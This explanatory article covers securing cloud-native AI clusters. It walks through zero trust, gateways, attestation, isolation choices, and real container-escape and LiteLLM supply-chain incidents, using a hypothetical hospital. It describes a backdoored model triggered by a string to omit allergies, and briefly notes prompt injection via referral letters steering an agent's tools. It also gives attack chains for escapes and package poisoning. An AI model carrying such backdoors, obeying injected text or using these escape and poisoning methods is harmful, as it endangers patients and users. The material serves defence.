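# Zero trust, API gateways and hardware roots of trust for securing cloud-native AI systems

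## What an AI cluster consists of and what the three controls do

Cloud-native AI systems run AI models inside containers and virtual machines, usually on servers full of graphics processors (GPUs) that a company rents from a cloud provider or shares with other customers. The infrastructure is much the same whether a model summarises medical notes or writes code. Three kinds of control, all older than today's language models, help protect it. Zero trust is a design rule under which a system trusts no request because of where it comes from, and checks each one for identity, permission and condition. An API gateway receives the calls programs make to one another's interfaces and applies such checks to them. A hardware root of trust is a component, usually in silicon, that lets an outside party verify what a machine is running.

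### The layers, from the server upward

The lowest layer of an AI cluster is the server, a computer in a data centre. A server for AI work commonly holds eight GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. Its parts run firmware, software stored on the device itself that starts before any operating system. The server also contains a much smaller computer, the management controller, which has its own processor and network connection and keeps running while the main machine is off. A technician in another building can use it to restart the server or replace its firmware. An intruder who takes over the management controller can do the same, and programs on the server may not detect it.

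Providers often install a hypervisor on the server, a program that runs several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A container is lighter because it shares an operating system with the other containers on the machine, though it has its own files and its own share of processor and memory. Kubernetes' *Overview* describes this isolation as "relaxed" compared with that of virtual machines. Most AI software now ships in containers because they start quickly and run the same way on a laptop as in a data centre.

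A large service needs hundreds of containers on many machines, often managed with Kubernetes, which Google released as open source in 2014. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a set of worker machines, called nodes, and a control plane that manages them. Containers run on the nodes in small groups called pods. In the control plane, an API server receives every command, a database called etcd stores all the cluster's data, a scheduler picks a node for each new pod, and controllers respond to events such as a node failing. On each node, an agent called the kubelet starts the containers and keeps them running. An attacker with administrator's rights on the API server can start any container on any node. An attacker who can read etcd can also read the passwords and access tokens that applications store in the cluster, unless someone has turned on encryption for them.

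The AI-specific layers sit on top. An inference server is a program, running in a container, that loads a model into GPU memory, takes in prompts and returns the model's output. The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, stored in one or more very large files. Users reach the model only through other software, such as a chat window or a records system, which calls an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another.

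Control of a lower layer in this stack usually gives access to the layers above it. A hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines it runs, and a node's operating system can read the memory of its containers. Encrypting the disks and network links does not prevent this. The chip maker NVIDIA explains in *Confidential Computing for AI* that a processor must decrypt data and models in memory before it can work on them, and that anyone in control of a lower layer can read them at that moment.

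### A hospital group as the running example

A hypothetical hospital group illustrates the choices at each layer. It rents 20 servers with eight GPUs each, 160 GPUs in total, to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 140 GB. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the inference server has to split the model over at least two GPUs. It also needs memory for the conversations in progress. Each of the 20 servers holds at least one full copy of the model.

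The hospital runs 40 internal services around the model, such as appointments, laboratory results and billing. It also runs an agent that reads patient records. An agent is a program in which the model chooses the next step and calls other services to carry it out. The provider administers the servers, their management controllers and firmware, and the hypervisor. The hospital administers the virtual machines and everything inside them, including the Kubernetes cluster.

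The hospital needs to keep its patient records secret, but it has little reason to hide the model's weights, which are public. It still needs to know that nobody has changed the weights, because an altered model could mislead a doctor. If the hospital later trains the model further on its patient records, the new weights may contain traces of those records and will need to be kept secret too.

### Backdoors, compromised suppliers and drift

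A backdoor is a hidden function in firmware, software or model weights that gives an attacker access or changes the system's behaviour when triggered. Suppose the hospital's model summarises records correctly except when a note contains one particular string of characters, which makes it leave out drug allergies. Ordinary testing would almost never include that string.

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker alters a component before it reaches the organisation that uses it. For example, an attacker might steal the account of a volunteer who maintains a small library that the inference server uses, then publish an update that also copies access keys to an outside address. The hospital then installs the malicious update through its normal update process. Attackers commonly deliver backdoors this way, though a dishonest employee can also plant one directly.

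Configuration drift is the gap that develops over time between the approved configuration and the one running. Drift can happen without an attacker, for example when an engineer opens a network port to find out why the agent keeps failing, fixes the fault and forgets to close the port.

Kubernetes corrects some drift by itself. Operators declare a desired state, and controllers keep moving the running state towards it, for instance by replacing a crashed container. But if somebody edits the desired state, Kubernetes enforces the edit just as it enforced the original. It also has no comprehensive system for configuring the underlying machines, so a changed firmware setting on one of the 20 servers may not appear in the cluster's records.

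### Zero trust

Companies long secured their networks with a perimeter firewall that kept outsiders out but let a machine inside reach most of the others. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicised the case against relying on a perimeter from 2004. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) dates the group's formation to 2003. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, then named the alternative zero trust. His *No More Chewy Centers* (2010) likened the usual network to an M&M, hard outside and soft inside, and argued for treating all traffic as untrusted, including internal traffic.

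The definition of zero trust in general use comes from *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) known as SP 800-207. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts and ideas for making accurate access decisions for each request, granting no more access than the task requires, on a network "viewed as compromised". The guideline is still the basis of US government practice. The *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote for military and related systems, names the principles in SP 800-207 as the core of any zero trust architecture.

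In a zero trust system, a policy decision point determines whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the traffic path opens or closes the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which issues the session credential and instructs the enforcement point.

The area behind the enforcement point is called the implicit trust zone. It resembles an airport boarding area, where passengers who have passed through security once mix with staff and aircrew and move between gates without being checked again. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the zone should be as small as possible. Zero trust shrinks the zone by moving checkpoints closer to the things they protect.

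A pod in a Kubernetes cluster accepts every inbound connection unless an administrator writes a rule that covers it, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. The hospital's 40 services therefore have 40 × 39 = 1,560 one-way paths between them, and its work requires only a fraction of these. An intruder in the appointments service could try to connect directly to the patient records.

Rose and colleagues list seven tenets, in short form as follows:

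1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication gets the same protection, wherever on the network it begins.
3. The system grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that will do the job.
4. A dynamic policy governs access. It takes in the state of the user, the application and the device, and possibly behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day or reports of an attack in progress.
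5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security condition of all its assets, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and recur while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

The crime at the centre of Kindervag's report shows why a correct password is not enough. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big American credit bureaus, and he had its clients' passwords and subscription codes. He sold access to a crime ring, which took about 30,000 identities. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had set up for the ring kept downloading credit reports until 2002. A customer, Ford Motor Credit, Noticed the theft, which the bureaus never did. A policy that also checked the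 device, the user's current employment and the volume of downloads would have given the bureaus several chances to refuse access. A stolen key belonging to the hospital's agent presents the same problem, since the agent routinely reads records all day.

The seven tenets are an ideal, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products, so the architecture can at least be built with what is on the market. The tenets apply inside an organisation and between partners, but not to anonymous members of the public. The hospital can set conditions for a nurse's laptop, but hardly any for a stranger's phone on its public website.

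Zero trust does less against the three threats than its reputation suggests. It limits how far a compromised component can reach, which matters a great deal if the inference server contains a poisoned library, but it does not establish whether the library is poisoned. NSA goes further and credits the validation of every access request with ensuring "the integrity of software and supply chains". That is fair where an outsider tries to alter a build system without permission. It does not hold for the volunteer's stolen account, which had permission to publish, or the hospital's own update process, which had permission to install.

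### The API gateway

The NIST report *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) describes a gateway as the host of many APIs. The gateway matches each incoming request to the right API, applies that API's policy, such as authentication or a rate limit, and passes the request to the service that answers it. A gateway sits on a boundary and is typically the only way across, so it is a natural place to enforce policy and keep logs. Usage limits also help control spending, since organisations that adopt AI commonly run up large bills on expensive AI interfaces by accident. A model gateway is a variant for language models that routes prompts to one or more model providers and usually holds the access keys for them.

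Companies have traditionally applied these checks only to outside callers, at the outer edge of the network. Chandramouli and Butcher argue that under zero trust the distinction between internal and external callers loses its meaning, because the perimeter shrinks to each running copy of a service. At the hospital, a gateway in front of the inference server can check every prompt that comes through it, but it can't check a call that goes straight from the billing service to the records service. If that gateway is the only checkpoint, such internal calls go unchecked, just as they do when a company checks only at the outer edge. How much of the traffic gateways cover depends on where they are placed and whether there is one central gateway or many small ones.

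### The root of trust and attestation

Gateways and policy engines are software, and the hospital runs them on servers whose firmware and hypervisor another company controls. If an attacker has altered those layers, any check that runs above them can return a false answer. Checking can start instead from a root of trust, a component that is assumed to behave correctly and on which trust in all later components depends. It may be a small security chip on the server's main board or a block inside the processor. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." NIST's *Hardware root of trust* entry describes an inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information.

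This seems at odds with the zero trust principle that no asset is inherently trusted. But Rose and colleagues concede that uncertainty in access decisions can be reduced but not eliminated, and the remaining uncertainty lies in the root of trust. The hospital now relies on a chip maker's design and signing keys instead of the provider's administrators and hypervisor. NVIDIA likewise says that its own hardware protection "minimizes who must be trusted". The hospital has less to trust, and what it trusts is more closely studied than a whole cloud company, but the chip maker is still a supplier, and suppliers are one of the three threats.

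Attestation lets a remote party use a machine's root of trust to check the machine. As the machine starts, it records measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of each piece of firmware, software or configuration, taken before that piece runs. An attestation is a signed report of these measurements, which the remote party compares with reference values, the known-good measurements for an approved machine. The hospital can therefore check a server it has never seen and withhold patient data or a decryption key until the report matches. The report will not match if measured firmware or software has drifted, or if someone has inserted a backdoor into it since approval. Measurements taken at start-up do not cover a port that an engineer later opens in the cluster's network rules, unless the design arranges for a new measurement. A match establishes only that the machine runs what the hospital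 approved, so a server running the poisoned library will pass if the hospital approved that library.

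## Deciding whom not to trust and how strongly to isolate workloads

Before the hospital can check a server's measurements or refuse a connection, somebody has to decide what the server should run and which connections the work requires. The hospital therefore starts with an inventory of machines, software, data and people. It can use the inventory to work out which parties it has reason to distrust, and then how strong a barrier each workload needs.

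### Listing assets, people and data flows

NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Discovery Phase* (2026) covers this stage in 14 activities, most of which involve collecting information. It advises organisations to protect their critical data, applications and services first, then every path that leads to them.

The user inventory combines the accounts from every login system with those stored in individual applications, and marks those with administrator rights. Merging the lists tends to reveal accounts of people who have left the organisation. In the guideline's example, an intruder tries a former contractor's stolen password and fails because the organisation has already disabled the account.

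For devices, NSA recommends a manual audit followed by scanning tools and network logs, which can reveal machines missing from the records. Each device gets a named owner. The guideline's examples are mostly laptops, phones and similar devices, so a team that runs AI has to add its GPUs, their drivers and the management controllers. The software inventory records the supplier, version, patch level, responsible team and dependencies of every application, whether bought, open source or written in-house. It is most useful when someone discloses a flaw in a library and the hospital needs to know within the hour whether it runs the affected version.

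The data catalogue records how sensitive each data set is, who owns it and where it has travelled. Patient data spreads further in an AI cluster than in an ordinary records system because it also ends up in prompts, the gateway's logs of those prompts, GPU memory during a conversation and possibly weights that the hospital trains further.

The NSA recommends checking the software and data inventories at least once a year, which is far too infrequent for a cluster where a container may last ten minutes. The hospital can instead query the Kubernetes API server every day for a list of the images running in the cluster, though this won't show the provider's firmware or hypervisor.

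The last step is to map the data flows. The organisation records its network traffic, draws the connections between users, services and data, and investigates those it did not expect. Suppose a month's recording at the hospital shows 130 of the 1,560 possible paths in use, and the staff can explain 124. The hospital should investigate the other six before writing a rule that permits them, because an intruder's connection looks like any other in a recording. The recording will also miss a billing job that runs once a year, so the hospital has to ask the service owners as well.

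For the assets that matter most, the result might look like this:

| Asset | Who must not read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public model weights | No restriction | The hospital's release team |
| Weights trained further on patient records | The provider, its other customers, outside suppliers | The hospital's release team |
| Prompts and patient records | The provider, its other customers, suppliers without a contract to process them | Clinical staff and authorised services |
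| The agent's key to the records service | Everyone except the agent and the security team | The security team |

### Three parties that distrust one another

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference architecture for running other companies' models on shared servers. It starts from a "three-way trust dilemma". The model's owner fears that the infrastructure operator will copy the weights. The operator fears that a customer's software is malicious and will try to take over the host. The data owner fears that the operator will look at the data during processing, and that the model's owner will misuse or leak it.

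The operator and the customer therefore need different kinds of isolation. An ordinary virtual machine protects the operator by confining the customer's software, but it does not protect the customer from the operator, because the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's memory. To protect the customer, NVIDIA proposes trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware-protected areas designed to stop the host operating system and hypervisor from reading or altering their memory.

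The hospital's case is simpler than NVIDIA's general one because the hospital uses a public model and has its own Kubernetes cluster. It mainly has to exclude the provider, which it can do by running each node as a confidential virtual machine, meaning a whole virtual machine inside a TEE.

If the hospital then licenses a proprietary medical model to run on the same servers, the model's owner has reason to distrust the hospital, whose administrators control the operating system on every node and could copy the weights from memory. A confidential virtual machine around the whole node would not protect the weights, because the administrators would still have access inside it. Each pod that loads the model needs its own confidential virtual machine, and the model's owner can withhold the decryption key until attestation succeeds.

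If the hospital ran the public model on its own servers, it could remove the outside provider from its list of untrusted parties, and ordinary virtual machines might be enough. Red Hat argues for confidential computing even there, because a malicious insider with administrator's rights can read memory as easily as a cloud provider can. That argument is reasonable for a bank with hundreds of administrators, but a hospital with four may benefit more from monitoring their activity.

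### From a shared kernel to encrypted memory

The options differ in what they remove from the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

An **ordinary container** runs on the node's own kernel, the core of the shared operating system. Programs request the kernel's services through several hundred system calls, and a flaw in the code behind one of them can give a container control of the node and every other container on it. Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw long after it becomes public. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for four years, according to *容器逃逸*, a page on container escapes from the Taiwanese technology magazine iThome. Containers add almost no processing or memory overhead, but they leave the kernel, the node's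 administrators, the hypervisor and the firmware in the trusted computing base.

A **sandboxed container** has a program between the workload and the host kernel. The best-known example is Google's gVisor, which intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself in a process with few privileges. An attacker has to break gVisor first, then attack the kernel through the much smaller set of calls that gVisor makes. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some programs do not run at all. The security benefit is smaller for GPU work because gVisor forwards GPU commands to NVIDIA's driver in the host kernel, so an attacker could still exploit a flaw in that driver.

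The sandbox itself can also have flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its OpenShell sandbox, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that let a program escape. At the same time, NVIDIA fixed another flaw that made it possible to bypass the sandbox's network rules.

A **lightweight virtual machine** gives the workload its own kernel. Kata Containers, the open-source project that NVIDIA's architecture relies on, runs each pod in a small virtual machine without requiring developers to rewrite their applications. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw inside the pod gains control of only that pod's kernel, and needs another flaw in the hypervisor or in the host code that serves it to reach the host. Each pod uses more memory because of the extra kernel and starts more slowly.

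The host code that serves a virtual machine is a weak point. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (October 2026) described an attack on the sandboxes of the cloud company Vercel, which runs each customer's code in a lightweight virtual machine. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai went through the host kernel's networking code without breaking the virtual machine's own boundary. Each packet that his virtual machine sent could carry back about 32 bytes of the host's memory. Reading a gigabyte would take about 31 million packets, but an access key takes only a few if the attacker happens to hit it. Yibelo also took control of the host on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that nobody in its security challenge had shown access to a customer's data.

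A **full virtual machine** relies on the same kind of boundary as a lightweight one. It removes nothing more from the trusted computing base and may add to it, since its hypervisor often emulates more hardware devices, each of which is more code to attack. People choose it because it can run a complete operating system that its owner patches and monitors, and because it can stay outside the Kubernetes cluster, with none of the cluster's credentials on it. It takes longer to start than a container and needs its own maintenance.

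The hypervisor can fail too. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers rented a virtual machine at DigitalOcean and used it to read about 127 GB of the server's memory, which can include the memory of other customers' machines. A 2022 security fix had introduced the flaw into KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. It affected only hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run its own virtual machines.

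This complicates the advice to use Kata. The hospital rents virtual machines, so it could run Kata inside them only if the provider switched on nested virtualisation, the feature that exposed the host on AMD servers. Kata fits better on bare metal, where the customer rents the entire server. NVIDIA designed its architecture for that setting.

A **confidential virtual machine** limits what an attacker gains from controlling the host, because the processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The hypervisor still starts the machine and allots it processor time, but it can read only ciphertext. The same should be true of anyone who reads the host's memory through a flaw like the one in KVM. For secrecy, the trusted computing base therefore no longer includes the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the provider's administrators. It still includes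 the chip maker's hardware and firmware and everything inside the virtual machine.

In *Agentic Zero Trust*, Halley and Polshakova tested an agent with and without confidential computing as it processed synthetic records containing names, social security numbers and access keys. Without confidential computing, they could use administrator's rights on the host to read the agent's memory, attach a debugger to it and dump the memory of its H100 GPU. All these attempts failed when they switched on Intel's confidential virtual machines and the GPU's confidential mode. They used the tools of an ordinary administrator, so the result is good evidence that confidential computing protects against a curious employee of the provider, but little evidence that it protects against someone who attacks the hardware.

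Confidential computing has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor. Red Hat points out that for years it covered only the main processor, so data lost its protection on reaching the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 generation closed that gap. The processor and GPU now encrypt the data they exchange, which slows transfers. This affects a job that constantly moves data back and forth more than a large model that stays in GPU memory for days. Operators also lose their usual diagnostic tools, because the protections that block intruders block those tools too.

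NVIDIA acknowledges that confidential computing does not correct flaws in the application or prevent the operator from shutting the workload down. It also does not protect network traffic between applications. Halley and Polshakova captured personal data from unencrypted traffic between the agent and the model server, and had to encrypt that connection separately.

### Sharing a GPU

GPUs are expensive, and many workloads leave them idle most of the time, so operators have an incentive to share them.

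With whole-device assignment, one virtual machine gets the entire GPU. The driver runs inside that virtual machine, and the server's hardware stops the GPU from reaching memory that belongs to others. Nobody else can use the GPU, even when it is idle. The provider has to clear the GPU's memory and check its firmware before the next customer gets it.

Hardware partitioning divides the GPU into fixed parts. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, can split an H100 into up to seven parts, each with its own share of the processing units, cache and memory. One part cannot read another's memory or use up its capacity. The parts still share a chip and its firmware, and if they serve containers on the same node, they also share a driver.

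Time-slicing lets several programs take turns on the same GPU. In the usual Kubernetes setup, nothing limits how much GPU memory each program takes, and a fault in one can crash the rest. The driver keeps their memory addresses separate, but that separation holds only if the driver has no exploitable flaw. Time-slicing suits developers on the same team who work with synthetic data, but it is a poor choice for programs whose owners distrust one another.

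The hospital's main model needs at least two whole GPUs, so it can't use a partitioned one. A speech-recognition model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up about 3 GB at two bytes per parameter, and would fit easily into the roughly 10 GB of memory in a one-seventh partition of an H100.

### Escapes through GPU software

On most systems, containers get access to a GPU through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects each container to the host's GPU driver as the container starts. The toolkit does part of this work with root privileges on the host, while handling an image that an untrusted party may have built. This combination has led to several serious vulnerabilities, listed here by CVE number.

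CVE-2024-0132 affected NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a specially crafted container image could gain access to the host's file system unless the system used CDI, a newer method of attaching devices. NVIDIA issued a fix in September 2024, but iThome reported that it was incomplete, and the remaining flaw was assigned CVE-2025-23359.

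Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a vulnerability that the cloud security company's researchers found in 2025. It scored 9.0 for severity, affected NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and let a malicious image take full control of the host. Wiz considered the danger greatest at cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU servers, since one customer could steal or alter the models and data of all the others on the machine. Private clusters were also exposed, because the attack arrives inside the image and the host does not need to be reachable from the internet. An attacker could have used it against the hospital by tampering with an image that the hospital downloads.

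Another flaw followed in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 8.5, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. According to both entries, an attacker could use the flaw to run code and gain privileges, though neither describes it as a container escape.

With a separate virtual machine for each customer, a malicious image exploiting the 2025 flaw would have gained control of only that customer's machine, because the toolkit would have run inside it. Reaching another customer would have required a second flaw, in the hypervisor. Wiz likewise advises at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, wherever customers share hardware. The virtual machine would not have protected the same customer's other containers, which is a reason to keep unrelated workloads on separate nodes.

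Researchers found all these toolkit flaws, but a breach that came to light in December 2026 was a real attack. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that an intruder used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into NHN Cloud's Gwangju data centre, where the company runs South Korea's National AI Data Center. The intruder reached a container, and malicious code later turned up on some of the hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers had also contacted outside addresses. The case shows that a provider's hypervisor can be compromised even when the provider is honest, which is the situation confidential virtual machines are designed for. It does not show that virtual machines failed as a barrier, because it is unclear how the intruder got from the container to the hypervisors. NHN Cloud has also not said which driver or flaw was involved.

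### What the hospital should choose

The **model server** handles prompts containing patient data on machines that the provider controls, so it should run in a confidential virtual machine with whole GPUs assigned to it. On H100 servers, NVIDIA's confidential mode for several linked GPUs gives all eight to one virtual machine, so each of the 20 servers would hold one large node. An ordinary container is enough inside the virtual machine if the hospital reserves these nodes for the model server, so that no other workload shares the kernel. If the provider does not offer confidential virtual machines with GPUs, the hospital has to change provider or accept, preferably in writing, that the provider's administrators could read the prompts.

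The **agent** needs no GPU, because it calls the model server over the network. But it holds a key to the patient records and reads text that other people wrote. A sentence hidden in a referral letter could steer the model into misusing its tools, so the hospital should treat the agent as a program that an attacker could control. It belongs in a sandboxed container on a separate group of confidential nodes. Kata would give a stronger boundary, but only if the provider allowed nested virtualisation. If the agent also runs code that the model writes, that code should run in its own disposable sandbox, without the key to the records.

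The **third-party tool**, say a program that turns scanned letters into text, comes from a small company as a finished container image that the hospital cannot inspect. It should run alone in a full virtual machine outside the cluster, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw or backdoor in it would find no other workloads or cluster credentials there. The letters contain patient data, so this virtual machine should be confidential too. If the tool needs a GPU, it should get a whole one, because time-slicing would make it share a driver with other workloads. The tool has to read the letters, so it could still send them to its maker. The hospital has to block that with network rules that only let the tool answer the agent.

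## Admitting only verified software and models

Isolation protects the hospital from its provider and from other customers, but not from a malicious library that its own staff install. The model server, the agent and the tools around them can depend on hundreds of open-source packages, and the model is a 140 GB download. The hospital can check these components when its build system fetches them, when it packs them into a container image, and before the cluster runs that image. An attack on a popular package in March 2026 shows what each check can catch.

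### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway, so it often holds an organisation's access keys for several model providers. Python programmers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository.

The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran it in their build pipeline, the set of automated jobs that tests and packages each new version. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP misused a Trivy service account to publish a malicious release. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A tag is a movable label for one version of the code, so projects that used a tag to fetch an old, trusted version received the malicious one instead.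 The altered scanner stole passwords and tokens from the build pipelines that ran it. Datadog traced the campaign from Trivy through several other targets to LiteLLM.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. On 24 March the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed by 1.82.8. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code. In 1.82.7 the malicious code ran only when a program loaded the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file, a type that Python processes every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the theft, as Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

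The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to other servers. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Willison also lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets among the targets.

Callum McMahon, a developer, discovered the malware because a bug in it made his computer run out of memory shortly after Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the .pth file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM, used Anthropic's Claude to confirm it on a fresh download, and reported it to PyPI. Willison's note on *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (2026) describes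 the transcripts McMahon shared. Version 1.82.7 had no .pth file and would not have caused this symptom, so the theft might have gone on much longer if the attackers had stopped at that version.

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI, which quarantined them, says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's download figures support the longer time. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would be only 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes. In 152 minutes there would be about 258,000, and the malicious versions would account for 46% of them. That fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM's warning covers anyone who installed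 the package up to 16:00 UTC. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the packages had been deleted by then.

The number of victims is less certain, because one build system may download the same package many times a day and an internal mirror may pass a single download to hundreds of machines. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives figures of over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, in a summary labelled as AI-generated. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads, so it probably includes pipelines that could have fetched the malicious versions as well as those that did. PyPI's count is still the firmest measure of the attack's size.

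### Pinning dependencies by hash

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different hash. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, including packages that other packages require. The installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. If the hospital's lock file had specified LiteLLM 1.82.6, a build on 24 March would still have installed that version. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image because its build used pinned dependencies and did not install the compromised packages.

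The hospital should apply the same rule to everything else its pipeline fetches. It can identify a container image by its digest, which is a hash of the image, and a GitHub add-on by the hash of a specific commit (a saved change to the code). A pipeline that referred to Trivy's add-on by commit hash would have kept using the old version when the attackers moved the tags. It could still have been compromised if the add-on downloaded the latest version of the scanner.

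Pinning is weakest during an update. An engineer who refreshed the lock file during the attack would have recorded the malicious version and its hash, and every later build would have installed it. PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published within a recent period, such as the last three days. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions in under three hours, so even a one-day cooldown would have prevented their installation.

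Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes. PyPI suggests pairing them with a vulnerability scanner, and notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security updates by default. A cooldown works only if somebody discovers the malware during the wait. Researchers scan new packages, but an ordinary user discovered the LiteLLM malware after a crash. An attacker could outlast a three-day cooldown by making the malware stay inactive for a week.

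### Provenance and signatures

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not where the file came from. Provenance fills that gap with a signed record of how, from what and by whom a pipeline produced the file. The usual scale for judging it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Its levels for builds are cumulative:

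| Build level | What the producer must do | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish provenance for each package | Honest mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version. Provenance at this level is easy to forge |
| 2 | Build on a hosted service that generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | Use a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build scripts | Tampering by another build, and forged provenance |

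Many projects sign with Sigstore, a free service, so that they don't have to guard a permanent signing key. The hosting platform first gives the build job a token that identifies the job and its repository. The job creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The job then signs the file's hash, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.

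Anyone who downloads the file can check the signature, the certificate and the log entry. They also need to check that the identity in the certificate is the one they expected. People sometimes skip this step, which makes the other checks almost useless, because an attacker can easily get a valid Sigstore certificate for their own account.

PyPI applies a similar idea to uploads. Its Trusted Publishers system gives a build job a short-lived upload token, so there is no permanent token to steal. It also lets users detect a release that did not come from the project's normal pipeline. A user who required provenance from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected the March packages, which were not built there, but would also have had to reject every legitimate version. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack and, by its own account, was then still adding SLSA provenance to its pipeline.

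### A malicious release with a valid signature

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff removed the file and decided to revoke the key, but never did. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

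The attacker then tried to change the release repository so that it would take the package from a malicious source. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement earlier the same week to speed up bug fixes, and any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

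On 21 October the project's own pipeline therefore "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0, as LiteLLM later put it. PyPI froze the release about 1 hour and 43 minutes later. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach. The official container image, which had been safe in March, was also malicious this time and stayed available almost an hour longer than the PyPI package.

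A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key, or a pipeline with a particular identity, signed exactly these bytes, but not what the bytes do. A thief can sign with a stolen identity, a dishonest developer can sign their own malware, and an honest developer can unknowingly sign a package with a malicious component. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's temporary keys, which are harder to steal but would not have stopped an attacker who could operate the pipeline.

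Provenance might not have exposed the October release either. The attacker had changed the build to fetch code from elsewhere, but it still ran in the genuine release repository, so a user who checked only the repository's name would have found nothing wrong. To detect the change, the user would have needed provenance that listed every input fetched during the build, and would have had to compare that list with the expected one.

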